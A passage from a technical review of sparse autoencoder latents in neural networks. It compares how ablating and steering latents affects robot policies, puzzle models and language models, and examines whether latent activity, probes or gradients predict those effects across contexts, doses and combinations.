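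Another test measured whether the edited images help to explain a latent. A language model was given two similar photographs and asked which one activated the latent more. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, it chose correctly 73.0% of the time when given examples with high and low activation, and 74.8% when also given edited images. Adding the edited images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. The visible effect of an edit therefore provides some information about when the latent is active, but it adds little to ordinary examples.

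### Robot policies

A robot's success on a whole task measures an edit's effect less directly than a class or a ranking does. Each movement changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up much as they do in generated text. Jin and colleagues showed how differently reconstruction error affects OpenVLA and π0.5. They also zeroed single latents in both models while keeping that error.

The researchers ranked the latents in several ways before testing them. One ranking was based on changes in activation at recurring events, such as the moment of grasping an object, and another on average activation over the whole task. For comparison, they also tested random latents that were active at least once. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, from zeroing one latent at a time. The unedited success rate was 68% for OpenVLA and about 96% for π0.5.

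| Place of the edit | Latents that change at events | Latents with the highest average | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The backbone of π0.5 processes the images and the instruction, and the action expert turns the result into movements. In OpenVLA, choosing latents by events clearly identified ones that mattered. In π0.5's action expert, setting nearly any highly ranked latent to zero stopped the robot from working. Some of that damage may occur because the later layers rarely encounter a zero from a latent that is almost always on.

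The effects extended beyond the events or tasks used to choose the latents. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues suppressed each of 30 latents on the task used to choose it and on a different one. Success in OpenVLA fell by 17.8 points on the original tasks and by 17.3 on the others. In the action expert, a milder edit lowered success by 24.0 points on the original tasks and by 26.9 on the others. These latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and gripping.

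In π0.5, suppressing a latent also had no clear advantage over using a direction found without an autoencoder. With the size of the edit held equal, suppressing a latent in the action expert's last layer reduced success from 99% to 77%. Moving the activation along a principal component, one of the directions in which activations vary most, reduced it to 79.5%, and a random direction reduced it to 89%. In OpenVLA, this comparison reduced the latent by 40% instead of zeroing it, and none of the edits had a measurable effect.

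Edits can also change how the robot moves without affecting whether it succeeds. Among OpenVLA runs that succeeded both with and without the edit, zeroing event-related latents moved the robot's hand an average of 4.5 cm from its original path, compared with 1.8 cm for random latents. In π0.5, amplifying a latent in the action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. But that latent came from the random group, and Jin and colleagues noticed it only after screening several.

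A follow-up with a different latent, tested on 30 new starting positions, found a smaller effect. Amplifying the latent by half raised the lift by 0.9 cm. This lift was 2.2 cm higher than when a random latent was amplified. Doubling the latent raised the lift by only 0.6 cm. When the robot had an unrelated instruction, amplification did not increase the lift. The edit could adjust a movement the robot was already making, but there is no evidence that it could produce a new one.

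### Grid puzzles and the random control

Random latents entirely changed the conclusion of *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026). The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has only 27 million parameters and solves puzzles without writing out its reasoning. It repeatedly updates two internal states, one more often than the other, then uses the slower one to score the possible contents of each cell in a grid. The puzzles were hard Sudokus, mazes, and ARC-AGI-2, in which the model must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids.

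Rodrigues and Kang trained autoencoders on the model's states and zeroed the 50 latents with the largest activations. They then did the same with 50 random latents. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Puzzle | Measure | 50 most active latents | 50 random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze | valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | cells with the correct colour | +1.27 | +1.28 |

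None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the 50 most active latents matter more than any others. The one exception was a smaller edit on Sudoku, where zeroing the top 16 latents lowered the score by 3.08 points and zeroing 16 random ones lowered it by 2.13. Without the random group, the Sudoku and maze results would look like evidence that the model relies on its most active latents.

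Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model spreads its computation across the whole state. The original model learns from only the last update in each round, so they also checked whether this training method was responsible. A version trained with gradients through all the updates in a round lost far more accuracy, but the loss was still nearly the same for both groups, at 29.64 points for the top 50 and 29.63 for the random 50.

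Another explanation is that much of the damage came from losing the reconstruction error, regardless of which latents the experimenters zeroed. They describe the model as continuing from the decoded state. If they did not add the error back, its loss affected both groups equally. This is more plausible because the dictionary is so sparse. Of its 2,048 latents, 1,799 were never active or were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random 50 from the whole dictionary would include only about six that were active more often, so zeroing them should do much less damage than zeroing the 50 most active. Running the model on the reconstruction with nothing zeroed would show how much of the drop comes from the missing error.

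The result also provides little evidence about latents with clear labels. Rodrigues and Kang chose latents by activation size, and on Sudoku they found none that corresponded clearly to a single property, such as a digit appearing twice in a row. They suggest ranking latents by attribution instead, which is how Marks and colleagues found the latents behind the gender bias.

### When the edited vector is the output

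In the search experiments, the edited embedding is the model's output, so adding c·d changes the output by exactly c·d. The only remaining step is a comparison with other vectors. Success therefore shows that the decoder direction is related to what makes documents similar, but not that later layers respond to the edit, because there are none. The church classifier is nearly the same case, since only one linear layer follows the edit. OpenVLA is too, since the edit came after the last layer and could affect the choice of movement only through the final output step.

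Language models are different when the edit is in a middle layer, because later layers may amplify the change, cancel it or make no use of it. The backbone of π0.5 is a closer comparison, since the action expert receives information from it only through attention. Zeroing any one of the tested latents there lowered the average success rate across all the tasks by less than 5 percentage points. Zeroing 16 random latents in the backbone's first layer reduced success on one set of tasks from 98% to 8%, but the same edit near the end of the backbone had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that later edits in the backbone can reach fewer layers of the action expert.

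## Whether a latent's activity predicts the effect of editing it

Researchers often choose which latents to edit by assuming that if a latent is active when a model does something, editing that latent should change what the model does. This is convenient because one run of the autoencoder over a body of text records the activity of every latent. The assumption held for the event-related latents in OpenVLA but not for the most active latents in the puzzle model.

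A latent's activity can fail to predict the effect of editing it for several reasons. The latent's encoder and decoder vectors may relate to different things, or later layers may not use what the decoder adds. A different latent that is active on the same texts may be the one that affects the model's processing. A large edit also produces activations that ordinary text never does, so ordinary text gives little information about how the model will respond to them.

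### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure what activates a latent separately from what the latent does to the output. For each latent, they apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also on this list.

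The output score comes from an edit. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the activation of the prompt's most active latent. Then they find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The full definition subtracts the same quantity for the unedited model, but on a neutral prompt this is close to zero, so a single edited forward pass is enough. The rank hardly matters for any token with a noticeable probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000, even the 50th-ranked token has a first factor of 0.9995, so the score is roughly the probability of the likeliest listed token.

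Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. A latent at layer 22, whose listed tokens are forms of "hair", had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, so someone reading the texts that activate it would not have been able to tell what it promotes.

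Editing a latent with a low output score may still change how the model processes its input. A layer-8 latent that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues raised it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. The output score was low because the edit did not promote "primary" itself, but "school" is a natural continuation if the edit made the model process its input as though the previous word were "primary". Similarly, raising a layer-18 latent for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

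A high output score may mostly reflect an edit's direct effect on the output. The score measures whether adding a latent's direction promotes the tokens that the direction already favours, and in the last layers little computation remains that could prevent this. Selecting by output score therefore finds latents that control the next word, and these may differ from the latents that change how later layers process the input.

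The selection did improve steering. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates generated text from 0 to 2 for including a concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The harmonic means of the three ratings for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Layer | Original benchmark result for latents | Arad and colleagues, no selection | Output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
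| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over the original results. Much of that improvement appeared before any selection, probably because they used different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

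*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same filter to 500 concept-latent pairs from layer 20 of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found no improvement. The model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the dose all differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

Good labels also only weakly predict good steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models. They scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict which new texts would activate each latent, and they scored steering with AxBench. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The study compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't directly show which latent to choose within one.

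Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much raising each one changed the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its most likely next tokens. This again takes one edited and one unedited forward pass. Steering scores averaged 52.5% higher than when latents were selected by output score, although part of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the best for each autoencoder. Among the selected latents, the correlation between labels and steering was about zero. A change in confidence shows that an edit has an effect, but not that the effect matches the latent's label.

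### Why natural prompts leave the effect open

Guo and colleagues prove that generally no statistic of a latent's activity on natural prompts can determine the effect of editing it, because the prompts show the model's response only along directions in which their activations differ.

Take a model with two-dimensional activations and two prompts, whose activations are (1, 2) and (3, 2). The model's outputs on them are 2 and 6. The second coordinate is the same on both prompts, so nothing in the data shows how the output depends on it. Every function of the form

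F(x) = 2x₁ + t(x₂ − 2)

gives the correct outputs, whatever the value of t, because the second term is zero on both prompts.

Now suppose a latent has the decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe that predicts the output from d · h, where h is the activation, sees this score rise from 2.2 to 3.4 while the output rises from 2 to 6. Its slope is 4 / 1.2, or about 3.33, so it predicts that adding d once will raise the output by 3.33. The true change is 2 × 0.6 + 0.8t:

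| Value of t | Outputs on the two prompts | Change the probe predicts | True change from adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 6 | +3.33 | +1.2 |
| −1.5 | 2 and 6 | +3.33 | 0 |
| −4 | 2 and 6 | +3.33 | −2 |

The observations are identical in all three rows, so any correlation, significance test or difference between group averages is identical too. Yet the edit can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The general proof uses the same construction, adding to the model's response a linear term that is zero on every observed prompt. The slope of that term can be set to give the edit any effect, positive, negative or zero.

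The proof applies when the average edit lies at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens, because a probe fitted to all the prompts of a task would mostly pick up differences between answers and lengths. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed activations in each group could vary in at most ten directions, out of the hundreds or thousands in the model's activations. Typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's magnitude was outside the observed directions.

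A larger and more varied set of prompts could cover every direction, and this argument would then no longer apply. A researcher who knew more about the form of the model's response could also rule out some values of t. But for anyone with access to the model, it is simpler to compute the gradient or make the edit.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Even with plenty of prompts, a linear probe can be wrong about the effect of an edit. Guo and colleagues break the gap between the probe's prediction and the attribution (the first-order estimate from gradients) into three terms.

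One term arises because the model's response is nonlinear. Suppose the output is x³ and the activation x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the curve's slope at each point is 3. A probe captures how outputs differ between prompts, which need not match how the output on a single prompt responds to a small change in activation.

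Another term comes from coordinates that vary together. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but editing the first alone does not change the output. Something similar can happen when an autoencoder spreads one concept over several latents that are active together, or when the edit is at a token position the probe does not read.

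The last term matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose a latent's activation x is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes the activation by 0 and −2, an average of −1. The probe's slope is ½, so it predicts an average effect of −0.5. The gradients are 0 and 1, so the attributions are 0 and −2, an average of −1. The true average effect is −0.5, so the probe is right and the average attribution is twice as large as it should be, even though the probe doesn't account for the edit being largest where the model is most sensitive. Attribution is only an approximation, and its advantage over a probe has to be shown by experiment.

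### The tests on four models

Guo and colleagues made that comparison with one autoencoder each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and adding numbers. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer. To choose candidate latents, they used a statistical method that ranks latents by how much their activity helps predict this log-probability, adjusting for the fact that some latents are active together.

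| Median or average result | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe's coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations whose direction the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose direction the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation of the gradient's predictions with the real effects | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
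| Correlation of the probe's predictions with the real effects | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The first row compares predictions for a small push along the decoder direction, and the probe's prediction is typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution's. Noise in the probes does not explain a gap this large. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, the median share was between 6.7% and 22.6%.

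The probe's success rates of 17–35% look worse than guessing partly because of how Guo and colleagues scored them. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent is inactive there, and they count a prediction of zero as wrong. This problem nearly disappeared when they gave probes the average over all positions. The averaged probes still overestimated the effects, and the sign of their predictions disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

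The gradient's predictions hold only for moderate edits. When Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction, scaled to the latent's largest natural activation, the measured response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4–24% of the candidates, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the gap was this large for 65–74%. The sign and size of an attribution are therefore of limited use for predicting the effects of the very strong edits common in steering.

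A prompt for Gemma-2-9B illustrates the difference between activity and effect. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The statistical method put latent 102779 first among 39 candidates for the task and latent 99439 only 23rd:

| Latent ablated | Rank by activity | Length of the edit | Predicted change | Real change | Probability of "Turkish" |
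|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779 | 1 | 97.0 | +0.012 | +0.015 | 0.353 |
| 99439 | 23 | 24.2 | +0.224 | +0.201 | 0.403 |

The changes are in standard deviations of the log-probability. Removing the top-ranked latent made an edit four times as long but had less than a tenth of the effect, and the gradient predicted both results. Ablating latent 99439 also raised the probability of the correct answer, so the latent had been lowering it. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

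Their comparison of selection methods is better evidence. In 28 combinations of model and task, they used each method to choose up to ten latents and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. Attribution sets also had larger effects in 23 of the 28 than sets chosen by the statistical method that accounts for latents being active together, but the average advantage could not be distinguished from zero. Activity is a better guide to edits when the analysis separates a latent's contribution from those of other latents active at the same time. The comparison measured only how much the answer's log-probability changed, so a larger effect is not necessarily the desired one.

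### Latents that may only register a number

A latent can also track the instruction for a behaviour without contributing to the behaviour. In August 2026 a researcher described a version of Gemma 4 E4B fine-tuned to adopt personality traits given as numbers in its instructions, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several latents had correlations of around 0.9 with the number and seemed to control the model's personality, but steering with them produced little or no reliable change in its responses.

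The researcher then built a direction from the difference between activations on high-trait and low-trait prompts, and adding this direction did change the personality in the generated text. Of the 32 latents most aligned with it, none tracked the number, while 11 distinguished anxious from calm language. The number-tracking latents may therefore have represented only the digits, which the model would still have to translate into a trait.

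The evidence for this explanation is weak. The overlap with the latents for anxious language partly results from the method, because both came from contrasts between high-trait and low-trait prompts. In a separate check, the neuroticism number barely correlated with how neurotic the responses were. If the fine-tuned model hardly used the number, editing a latent that tracked it would have little effect. The split also did not appear for refusal, where the latents that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with the direction that changed refusals.

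### When activity does predict the effect

Jørgensen and Hansen obtained good steering from latents they chose mainly by activity. They used question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", rather than describing a latent from its strongest examples. They treated each latent as a classifier that assigns a tag when the latent is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. A latent scored well only if it was active on most posts with the tag and on few others. After filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

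On AxBench, latents matched to tags from several of the forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so the match between activity and tags was enough to find effective latents. Latents selected using labels from a public database instead of the tags still steered better than random ones.

This result is compatible with those of Guo and colleagues because the two studies tested different predictions. Jørgensen and Hansen had to predict only which broad topic a strong edit would introduce, and they tuned the edit's strength separately for each latent. Guo and colleagues had to predict the size and sign of the change in a particular answer. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball may well promote words about baseball when raised, but its activity is little help in predicting how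 ablating it would change the answer to a question about Turkey. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels were also better tested than usual, since they had to hold across at least 50 posts rather than a few top examples.

### Descriptions of both inputs and effects

One remedy is to describe a latent's inputs and its effects separately. Liu and colleagues built an automated agent that writes three descriptions of each latent: what activates it, what increasing its activation promotes, and how the two are connected. The agent tests the descriptions and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

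To test the description of the inputs, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and similar ones that should not. At least 80% of each group must behave as predicted. To test the description of the effects, the agent raises the latent in a context where it is already active and records the changes in next-token logits, without generating text. The score is

output score = (logit gains on tokens that fit − logit losses on tokens that fit) / total logit gains

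This measure shares a name with Arad and colleagues' output score but is unrelated to it. Suppose raising a latent for cats adds 3 to the logit of "cute", 2 to "lovely" and 1 to "the", and subtracts 1 from "fierce". The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. A looser description that also covers "fierce" scores 4/6, or 0.67, because the edit made that word less likely. A score of 0.5 is enough to pass.

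Liu and colleagues applied the method to 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For the 215 whose input and effect descriptions both passed, they compared the two:

| Relation | Share | Latent is active on | Raising it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
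| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" |

So 70.7% of these latents activated on one meaning and promoted a different one. That figure overstates how often a label based on activity would mislead someone, because most of the differences are mild. Few people would be surprised that a tourism latent promotes the names of destinations. It is harder to guess that a latent active on the word "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", yet Liu and colleagues count both pairs as related. The classifications are also uncertain, since two researchers who independently classified 40 latents chose the same relation for 70% of them.

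The descriptions helped choose latents for steering. In the test on Gemma-2-2B described above, Liu and colleagues asked a language model to judge from the descriptions and their scores which latents would steer well. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, steering scores were 23.2% higher than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. However, producing the descriptions took about 760,000 language-model tokens per latent, which is impractical for a whole dictionary.

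An approach that takes less compute is to predict an edit's side effects from properties measured without making the edit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the geometry of the decoder directions, which latents are active together, and a latent's direct effect on the logits. Together, these were better than the latent's frequency or the size of its activations at predicting how consistent an edit's effect was across contexts and how much the edit disturbed other latents.

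### What activity is still good for

A latent's activity is still the natural evidence for what information it carries. A latent that is reliably active on baseball is useful for detecting baseball in a text, whether or not the model relies on that latent.

Guo and colleagues recommend using activity to find candidate latents, then measuring the effect of the specific edit. Attribution can rank latents by their estimated effect on a readout, but the ranking does not show what they represent. Activity can suggest what a latent represents and which prompts to use to test that interpretation. In the Turkish example, activity narrowed a dictionary of 131,072 latents to 39, including one with a substantial effect. A gradient was enough to identify that latent among the 39.

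## How an edit's effect varies with context, dose and combination

A gradient or a test edit gives a latent's effect on one prompt, at one dose, with no other latents edited. To be usable as a control, a latent must also have that effect on other prompts, have a stronger effect at larger doses, and combine predictably with other edits. Latents often fail all three requirements, and a dictionary can stop fitting its model after the model is trained further.

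### One latent in many contexts

Ablating a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so at the edited layer the change points the same way on every prompt. The later layers turn that change into a change in the logits, which can differ between prompts. To measure this variation, Hoang and colleagues ablated a latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits changed at the position where the model gives its answer. This produces one vector per context, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. If the vectors all point the same way, the latent has a fixed effect that an operator could rely on.

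The shape of this collection may depend on the latent's role. A value-like latent carries information that the model learned in training. For example, a latent for Paris could contribute the same information whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on content from the prompt. In a copying task, it might help the model repeat an earlier word, whatever that word is.

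Hoang and colleagues looked for value-like and pointer-like latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three autoencoders with about 65,000 latents each. These were a ReLU, a TopK, and a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is a TopK variant that learns nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. For value-like latents, they used the RAVEL test to search for the latents needed to change which country the model assigns to a city. For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks whose prompts define what the model has to do. A latent qualified if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples, and on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the prompt families.

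They then ablated each task's pointer-like latents together, on examples that the unedited model answered correctly. For comparison, they ablated equally large sets of other latents with similar activity. The results for the TopK autoencoder were:

| Task | What the model has to do | Latents ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after ablating other latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and repeat the word that followed it | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
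| Labelling | Give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | Complete a rule such as "Every storpist is a" | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | Translate a word into the language used in the prompt's examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Translation is a mixed case because the prompt sets the language but the answer comes from stored vocabulary. Editing the ReLU latents had less effect, leaving accuracy between 71% and 96%, but in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, editing the chosen latents did more damage than editing the others. The model therefore uses these latents, at least as groups.

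To test whether a latent's effect had a fixed direction, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine between the logit changes over every pair of contexts. An average of at least 0.80 counted as a single direction. If a latent failed this test, they checked whether its effects lay at opposite ends of one line, formed a few clusters, or varied along at most eight directions. The table leaves out value-like latents with measurable effects in fewer than eight contexts.

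| Shape of the logit changes | Pointer-like, all autoencoders (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| A few directions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Opposite ends of a line, or clusters | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Spread over many directions | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
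| No shape fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Few latents in either group have effects with a fixed direction. Depending on the autoencoder, 14–36% of value-like latents have effects that vary along a few directions (second row), but almost no pointer-like latents do. For example, ablating a latent for France might favour other countries on one prompt and other languages on another, so its effects would vary along a few directions instead of one.

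### Why a latent can matter without a fixed effect

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "apple" and "car", and a latent helps the model copy words. When the correct answer is "apple", ablating the latent changes the two logits by (−3, 0). When it is "car", ablation changes them by (0, −3). The correct word's logit falls by 3 both times, so the latent matters on both prompts, but the cosine between the two changes is zero. Adding their average, (−1.5, −1.5), to the logits on every prompt would not affect which word the model copies, because it leaves the margin between the words unchanged.

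A latent might make a later attention head copy more strongly from an earlier position. The head's contribution to the residual stream then depends on the word at that position, so a suitable readout is the logit of the correct word for each prompt. Measuring the logit of one fixed word would make the latent's effect look inconsistent across prompts.

The choice of readout matters for value-like latents too, because the cosine is computed over the entire vocabulary. Suppose ablating a latent always lowers one token's logit by 1 and also moves the logits of 100 other tokens by 0.1 each, up or down at random. The squared length of each change is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, and the dot product of two such changes is about 1, so their cosine is about 0.5. This latent fails the test for a fixed direction even though its effect on the first token never varies. For most latents, the results therefore rule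 out a stable effect on the whole distribution, but not on a particular logit margin.

The comparison between the two groups is also rougher than their names suggest. The RAVEL search kept 12,900 latents of the ReLU autoencoder, about a fifth of the dictionary, and probably not all of them concern cities or countries. There are only 239 pointer-like latents, even counting repeats across tasks, and all of them come from one layer of one model.

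*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* gives similar evidence from four models, using addition instead of ablation. It added one unit of a latent's decoder direction at the last token, in contexts including some where the latent was inactive. It then compared each context's logit change with the latent's average change using the absolute cosine, which counts even a reversed effect as consistent. The mean was 0.80–0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54–0.61 in GPT-2 Small, and only 0.17–0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

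These numbers look more favourable than those of Hoang and colleagues partly because they compare each change with the average instead of with another single change. Vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0.80 have a cosine of about √0.80, or 0.89, with their average direction. The typical latent falls below 0.89 in all four models. The ranking of the models also matches the number of layers left after the edit, which is one in Pythia, four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. More layers give a prompt more opportunity to change the effect, although these models also differ in size, dictionary and activation length.

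### A larger dose of the same edit

The most detailed study of dose, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, measured text sampled with the edit applied throughout the answer, so it does not isolate the edit's effect on a single forward pass.

One experiment used a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which is active when the model outputs statements that it is only a language model and has no feelings. The experiment added different doses of the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one, at every token of the prompt and the answer. The model answered eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each. A dose of 500 is roughly a third of the average length of this model's activations on the prompt.

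| Dose | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words, relative to unedited answers | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Raising the latent removed the disclaimers, although from its label one would expect more of them or a rate still near the ceiling. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with sentences such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection." Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only part of what the direction does.

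The last two columns weaken the result, because the fall to 0% mostly reflects a breakdown in the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, and none were at +1,000. A standard check for broken text flagged no answers at +500, because it looks for very short answers and for words or characters that repeat without a break, while the model was repeating whole phrases.

Lowering a similarly labeled latent in Gemma-2-2B by 200 gives a cleaner example. It reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. These answers had 98% of the usual variety of words, and 88.9% showed no heavy repetition.

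Two other Qwen latents show what the alternatives look like. The measure was the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary such as "consciousness" or "reality", on three introspective prompts and three requests for a recipe or instructions:

| Dose | Latent for humans creating art | Latent for metaphysical questions |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0% | 2.8% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
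| +500 | 98.6% | 51.4% |
| +1,000 | 91.7% | 1.4% |

The art latent responds steadily until the end of the range, reaching a rate of 98.6%, which means that the vocabulary also appears in nearly every recipe and set of instructions. The metaphysics latent appears to rise and fall like the disclaimer latent, but its philosophical vocabulary disappeared because the model was no longer writing sentences. At +1,000, the standard check flagged 88.9% of the answers as broken. A later blind review of the edits that had shifted vocabulary most judged the art latent's text degenerate as well, despite its steady response.

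An edit can produce a new voice at a middle dose even if its effect on each logit is linear in the dose. Suppose that at dose c the model can continue with a disclaimer, whose logit is 2, a contemplative answer, whose logit is c, or a repeated word, whose logit is 3c − 8. The contemplative answer has the highest logit only when c is between 2 and 4.

| Dose c | Disclaimer | Contemplative answer | Repeated word |
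|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |

Each unit of dose has the same effect on the logits across the dose range, yet the most likely continuation changes twice. This case cannot be distinguished from sampled text alone from one in which later layers respond differently to a larger edit. Measuring logit margins at a fixed position could distinguish the two, because in the first case every margin would change linearly with dose.

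It is unclear how common such middle-dose switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen latents most specific to introspective answers and found no further coherent case. They attribute this to the model, which was already repeating phrases at the doses that changed its vocabulary. One of the screen's criteria also made coherent cases harder to find, because it excluded text that was too surprising under the unedited model. A coherent change of voice is more surprising than repetition, which is easy to predict. The disclaimer latent's answers at +500 were 6.8 times as surprising as normal ones, while a string of repeated words and commas from another latent was only 1.3 times as surprising.

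### Adding effects together

Latents contribute to the residual stream by simple addition, but their effects on the output need not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active latents at one position and ablating random subsets of them. For each prompt they tried 384 subsets, keeping each latent with a probability of one half and leaving the reconstruction error in place. They then fitted the sum

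predicted response = θ₀ + the θᵢ of every latent i that remains

to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. Their measure is the average squared error of this prediction divided by the variance of the response, so 0 means that the effects add up perfectly.

The error was small for many behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a median of 0.022 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral. The dictionary partly explains this, because the median rose to 0.120 when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents' contributions with other directions spanning the same space. The latents gave a lower error than these substitutes in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Copying and agreement were more additive than factual recall.

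The error on this measure can be small even when two latents interact substantially. Suppose a response is 0 with neither latent A nor B active, 1 with only one active, and 3 with both. The best additive fit predicts −0.25, 1.25 and 2.75, which gives an error of 0.0625 / 1.1875, or about 0.05. But starting with both latents active, ablating either one alone lowers the response by 2. Adding these two falls gives 4, but ablating both latents lowers the response by only 3. Adding the effects of single ablations may therefore mispredict the effect of a joint ablation even where Ma and colleagues find nearly additive behaviour. Including a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations.

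Steering was much less additive than ablation. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B in 1,024 ways and measured the overall response on 1,400 exam questions. Predicting the combined response by summing the separate effects left an error of 0.64, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced it only to 0.39. One possible reason is that ablation removes parts of an activation that the model itself produced, whereas steering adds the same directions on every prompt. The two experiments also measured different responses, so the type of edit may not account for the whole difference.

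### Three latents that fail together

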